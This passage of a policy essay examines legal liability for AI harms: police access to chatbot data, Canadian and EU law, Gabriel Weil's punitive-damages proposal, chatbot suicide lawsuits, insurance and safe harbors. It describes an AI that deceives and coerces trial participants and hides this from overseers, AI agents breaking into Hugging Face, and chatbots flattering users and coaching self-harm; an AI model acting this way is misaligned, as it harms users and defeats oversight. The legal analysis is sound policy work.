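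If people expect someone to read their chats, they may also stop asking for help. The journalist Noor Al-Sibai reported an angry public reaction when OpenAI first announced that it might contact the police, but that doesn't show whether people stopped asking for help. A developer could test this by introducing alerts in some regions before others, then comparing how many users raise suicidal thoughts and how many reach a helpline or a hospital.

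Police use of chatbot data may be growing. Government requests for the content of OpenAI users' conversations rose from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026, and requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 earlier content requests. More users and greater awareness among detectives could explain much of the increase. The figures don't show which crimes the police were investigating.

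Canada's Bill C-34 could push companies further by creating new safety duties for chatbots and a commission to enforce them (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which campaigns against the bill, says chatbots would have to interrupt conversations in which users express an intention to kill or seriously hurt themselves or others, and refer the users to crisis services (Epoch Times, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*). Companies would also have to disclose any criteria they use for telling the police about a risk to someone else.

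Neilson acknowledges that the bill requires companies to disclose their criteria, not to report more people. His stronger argument is that a company facing large fines for missing a threat, and none for a needless police visit, will probably report too many users. The commission could correct this with guidance on when to contact the police, which it would be able to issue, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

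Canadian regulators have also pressed OpenAI on privacy. In May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones found that OpenAI had lacked valid consent for some of its uses of personal information, according to Mondaq's *Canada's OpenAI Findings*. Their investigation covered the data used to build older models, including users' conversations, but not police referrals. But a company could satisfy both sets of officials more easily if it told users plainly when it reads, keeps and passes on what they write.

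OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027. Rijo points out that the company hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the error rate of its age checks. To show whether monitoring is spreading into ordinary policing, the reports would need to give the suspected offense behind each referral, how many referrals led to charges, and how many involved people who turned out to pose no threat.

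## Tort liability for everyday and catastrophic harm

British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting is one of many that try to hold an AI company responsible for harm its product allegedly helped to cause. Most of these suits rely on tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed. The Center for AI Safety includes clear liability in its list of shared policies, as do Arnold and Toner. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to prevent all kinds of harm, including those no legislator has thought of. But this incentive works only if victims can prove who harmed them and the company has enough money to compensate them.

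### Negligence, defective products and strict liability

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and the failure injures someone. American courts sometimes decide what is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose a $50,000 test would catch a fault that has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million injury. The expected benefit is $100,000 (0.01 × $10 million), so skipping the test would be unreasonable.

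Product liability covers goods with a bad design, a manufacturing flaw or inadequate warnings. One common test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect.

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. American law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants to treat frontier AI in much the same way.

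Under any of these rules, a company that expects to pay for the injury will run the $50,000 test. The rules have different effects when nobody yet knows how to make a product safe. If no developer researches why its models deceive testers, a court probably won't call one developer negligent for skipping that research. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the resulting harm either way, so it gains from any research that costs less than the damages it prevents.

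The incentive is much weaker if few victims sue. If only one in ten people with such an injury discovered the cause, the company would expect to pay $10,000 and would save money by skipping the test.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

A company worth $100 billion loses about the same amount whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it no reason to prevent the additional $900 billion of damage. According to Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

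*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts charge for the risk of catastrophe in smaller cases. They would award punitive damages, meaning money beyond the victim's own loss, when an accident suggests that the same system could have caused a catastrophe.

Suppose a fault in an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 million. The same fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a smaller accident that the developer can afford to pay for. If the developer has to pay an extra $1 billion whenever that accident happens, the expected extra payment is also $1 million (0.001 × $1 billion). The developer then has as much reason to fix the fault as if it could pay for the catastrophe.

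| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected loss | Extra damages for each smaller accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $10,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in a million | $1 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $100 billion |

A jury would have great difficulty deciding which row applied, and most companies couldn't pay the amount in the last one.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into joining, and hides this from its overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. A jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant gets $20 million in punitive damages.

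That award reflects the whole expected loss only if an accident like this was certain to happen and lead to a judgment. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million. The jury would have to award $20 billion to give the developer the full incentive.

Current law is a serious obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, which Weil expects would be hard to prove in most AI cases. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. State courts and legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they can't change the constitutional limit on the size of awards.

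In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might prevent smaller accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. In the hypothetical case, a developer might add a filter that stops 90% of the small accidents but doesn't fix the underlying fault. The developer's expected payment would fall from $1 million to $100,000, while the chance of a catastrophe would stay the same.

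Weil addresses this by basing the extra damages on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a developer saves most by fixing faults that could also cause a catastrophe. A jury could also raise the award to $10 billion because the filter has made the accident ten times rarer. That would restore the incentive in theory, but the award must grow as the accident becomes rarer, and eventually the developer can't pay it.

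### Rulings and settlements on chatbot injuries

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims about the chatbot's design and missing warnings to proceed. eWeek's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* says the judge ruled that chatbot apps can be products, while Mondaq says that question remained open. The order treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

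In January 2026, before the case reached trial, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle it along with suits by other families. According to Fortune (2026), they didn't disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. The ruling may encourage other plaintiffs, but it doesn't bind other courts, and nobody proved that the chatbot caused the boy's death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. In February 2026, an order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* coordinated their suit with others. The group had twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage similar cases, but it doesn't decide whether the claims are true.

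Two other rulings from April 2026 were also preliminary. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. The judge found that related state court cases wouldn't resolve all of the suit's claims. A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That order could protect the woman who sued even if she receives no damages.

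### What plaintiffs allege and OpenAI disputes

The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). National Law Review reports that plaintiffs in the coordinated cases also allege that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market without adequately testing how its tendency to flatter affected users' mental health. OpenAI denies the Raines' claims. In its answer, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it argues that to the extent that anything caused Adam's death, his misuse of ChatGPT was at least part of the cause.

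Causation is the hardest issue in many of these cases. A court has to ask whether the person would still have died without the chatbot, and whether the company could have foreseen the death. A distressed teenager may have had other troubles, and people can respond very differently to the same words.

When a chatbot user attacks someone, the attacker's own decision comes between the chatbot and the injury. OpenAI has used this argument against suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It said it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT is a product. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss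 those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

The companies changed their products while the early suits were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. Regulators and reporters were pressing both companies at the time, so the lawsuits may be only part of the reason. The changes show that the companies took new precautions, but it doesn't yet follow that fewer people are being injured.

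### European and American law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove.

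The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and some loss of data. It doesn't cover discrimination or loss of privacy alone. It also removes countries' option to cap a company's total liability for injuries from identical products at €70 million. This could matter after a very large accident, although it doesn't increase the amount the company is able to pay.

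A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims for harm caused by careless use of AI, including discrimination. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Someone rejected by a biased program therefore has to rely mainly on anti-discrimination and data protection law.

US senators introduced bills in 2025 that would change liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. The RISE Act would protect developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if they published enough information about their models. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the AI.

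California's AB 316 became law the same year. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still dispute causation, foreseeability and each party's share of the blame (DLA Piper, 2025). The law applies whether a chatbot injures a teenager or an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, so it could help victims of both kinds of harm if they can prove the rest of their case.

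### Harms that lawsuits miss

Some present harms are too small per victim or too hidden for lawsuits to prevent. If a pricing program overcharges 5 million people by $20 each, the total is $100 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $20. Class actions can combine such claims if someone discovers the pattern. Weil thinks tort law cannot compensate for other harms, such as disinformation and election interference.

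Discrimination law often works better than tort law for rejected job applicants, because it allows statistics about a whole group as evidence. In 2025, a federal judge let a case against Workday, a hiring software company, proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over. They sued under a law against age discrimination, and the judge had not decided whether the software discriminated.

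Catastrophic risk poses a different problem, because Weil's proposal needs a smaller accident first and a victim willing to sue. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was much closer to what worries safety researchers than anything in the suicide cases. But if the victim of a break-in like that had lost $1 million, an extra $1 billion in damages would be 1,000 times its loss. A business might also prefer to settle privately with a company whose products it uses, and then no jury would consider the larger risk.

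Chatbot injury cases would rarely fill this gap. A jury might conclude that a model flattered a distressed user because the developer trained it to please people, but that fault may have little to do with whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Adding large damages for catastrophic risk to every wrongful death case would punish developers even when nobody had shown that they took such a risk.

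Open weights make causation even harder to prove. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. Investigators would also have to establish which model the terrorists used. Weil doesn't think a court could hold Meta liable if its model only helped Chinese developers catch up, and the competitive pressure then made OpenAI careless.

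The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This protects volunteers who publish models, though they probably couldn't pay for a serious injury anyway. Their victims have to sue someone else, such as a company that put the model into a product.

### Insurance and its limits

Weil would require developers to buy insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Insurers would have a reason to examine models before release and charge more for riskier ones, so a reckless developer would immediately pay more. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself couldn't deploy the model. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk by Weil that February in which he combined this requirement with strict liability and punitive damages.

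Insurers may not want to cover harm from AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A small company whose chatbot gives a customer harmful advice might then have no coverage, and the customer might get no compensation. Compulsory insurance would help in such cases because the losses are small enough for an insurer to pay.

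Tort liability would help much less with catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, notes that the insurance market Lloyd's doesn't cover severe state-backed cyberattacks, because the losses could far exceed what insurers can absorb. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that a lawsuit against Anthropic cites the company's November 2026 filing with the US securities regulator. According to the complaint, Anthropic wrote in the filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

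If that is true, requiring full coverage would amount to banning the most dangerous models. Weil's version is less strict, since insurers would pay only for smaller accidents and the punitive damages attached to them. But California and some other states don't allow insurance against punitive damages. Unless those states changed their law, insurers there would have no financial stake in the punitive damages, which are supposed to stand in for the catastrophe.

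Another model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required American nuclear plant operators to buy insurance but capped their liability for an accident. Operators now have about $16 billion available between them, which would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion loss. Weil opposes such a cap for AI because, unlike with reactors, nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. With a cap, developers would not bear the full cost of the risk he most wants them to reduce.

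### Suing to prevent a catastrophe

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to prevent a catastrophe. They want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their current best models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the plaintiffs include the Alliance for Secure AI and the Heat Initiative, a child safety group. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, so they don't have to wait for an injury and then prove the amount of damages.

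Several states have addressed both kinds of harm in the same lawsuits. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Florida, which sued in June, later asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

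The same legal team can address both present harms and catastrophic risk, which saves money and may attract more public support. But evidence that a chatbot encouraged self-harm doesn't show that a self-improving model would escape control. A judge could accept the claim about self-harm and impose a penalty, but refuse to issue an order based on the claim about loss of control.

### Disclosure, refusals, logging and silence

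Lawsuits can force companies to make internal documents public, as American lawsuits against tobacco companies did with millions of pages. In discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant evidence, the families suing OpenAI could learn whether employees had warned managers about ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users. If an AI company settles early, as Character.AI did, its internal documents may never come out. Discovery can also expose other users' conversations, as it did in The New York Times's case against OpenAI.

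Fear of lawsuits may also lead companies to make chatbots refuse more questions. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, are suing OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication and told her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their argument that OpenAI should have blocked prescription advice, as it did the copying of protected text. A narrow ban on unsupervised plans to stop a drug could prevent such a death, but a company worried about lawsuits might block all questions about medicines, including whether to take a tablet with food.

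Other suits could encourage companies to monitor users. The parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib say that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that OpenAI alerted nobody although it could flag dangerous conversations (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Their lawyers include Tech Justice Law (2026), which announced three new suits against OpenAI that week. If courts accept the parents' argument, companies will have a strong reason to read and keep more of what teenagers write.

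Liability could also lead AI companies to monitor their users less. OpenAI's defence in the Florida shooting cases is that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. This is harder to argue for a company that reads its users' messages, so a lawyer might advise it to read fewer of them. Whether liability increases or reduces monitoring may depend on whether courts penalize companies for failing to look or only for ignoring what they found.

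Candor about AI's dangers also carries legal risk. The nonprofits' complaint uses executives' warnings about AI as evidence against them, including a 2015 remark by Sam Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Other executives may decide to keep such fears to themselves, and safety staff may stop putting concerns in writing. Securities law limits this silence by requiring companies that sell shares to the public to disclose serious risks. Federal courts also generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, so a company can fix a fault without giving them that evidence.

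### Regulation or a safe harbor instead

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should have a secondary role, mostly filling gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. A regulator can require a company to test a model for weapons risks before anyone is hurt, even if the company couldn't pay damages. They also worried that strict liability would hinder innovation. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), thinks courts know too little about AI's wider benefits to impose strict liability. Courts would be comparing a visible injury with unnoticed benefits to thousands of other people.

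Weil replies that governments can subsidize AI's benefits directly without excusing developers from paying for the harm. He adds that a regulator also has to estimate the risk, and before the system has failed, while a jury can learn from the failure. Regulators are better at enforcing known precautions than at getting companies to invent new ones.

Weil is right that liability and regulation both require an estimate of the risk, but a jury needs a more exact one than a regulator does. A regulator can require the same test whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, while a jury applying Weil's formula would have to choose between $100 billion and $1 billion in damages. Weil also accepts that liability alone can't stop foreign governments from stealing a model and that open models may need direct regulation, so he would still use some regulation alongside liability.

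A safe harbor protects a company from some liability if it meets a set standard. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a draft of that bill that gave developers civil immunity for harm from AI systems that an approved private body had certified. A later draft only made courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could try to prove otherwise.

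SB 813 as signed doesn't limit liability. Under the final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability. The voluntary system takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. By July 2026, the immunity had been removed, and AI safety groups supported the bill while technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

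Full immunity would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but families would have lost their claims whenever a certifier missed a danger. It would also have removed the financial reason to do more than the standard required. A compromise would protect certified developers only from Weil's extra damages and still make them compensate anyone they injured. Families like the Raines could still sue, and developers would still benefit from passing demanding tests for catastrophic risk.

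Researchers could test Weil's proposal before any legislature adopts it. They could present a hundred mock juries with the same invented accident and expert testimony, and ask each to set the extra damages. If most awards were within a factor of two or three of each other, developers and insurers could plan around them. If they ranged from $10 million to $10 billion, a developer would have little idea how much money it would save by making its model safer.
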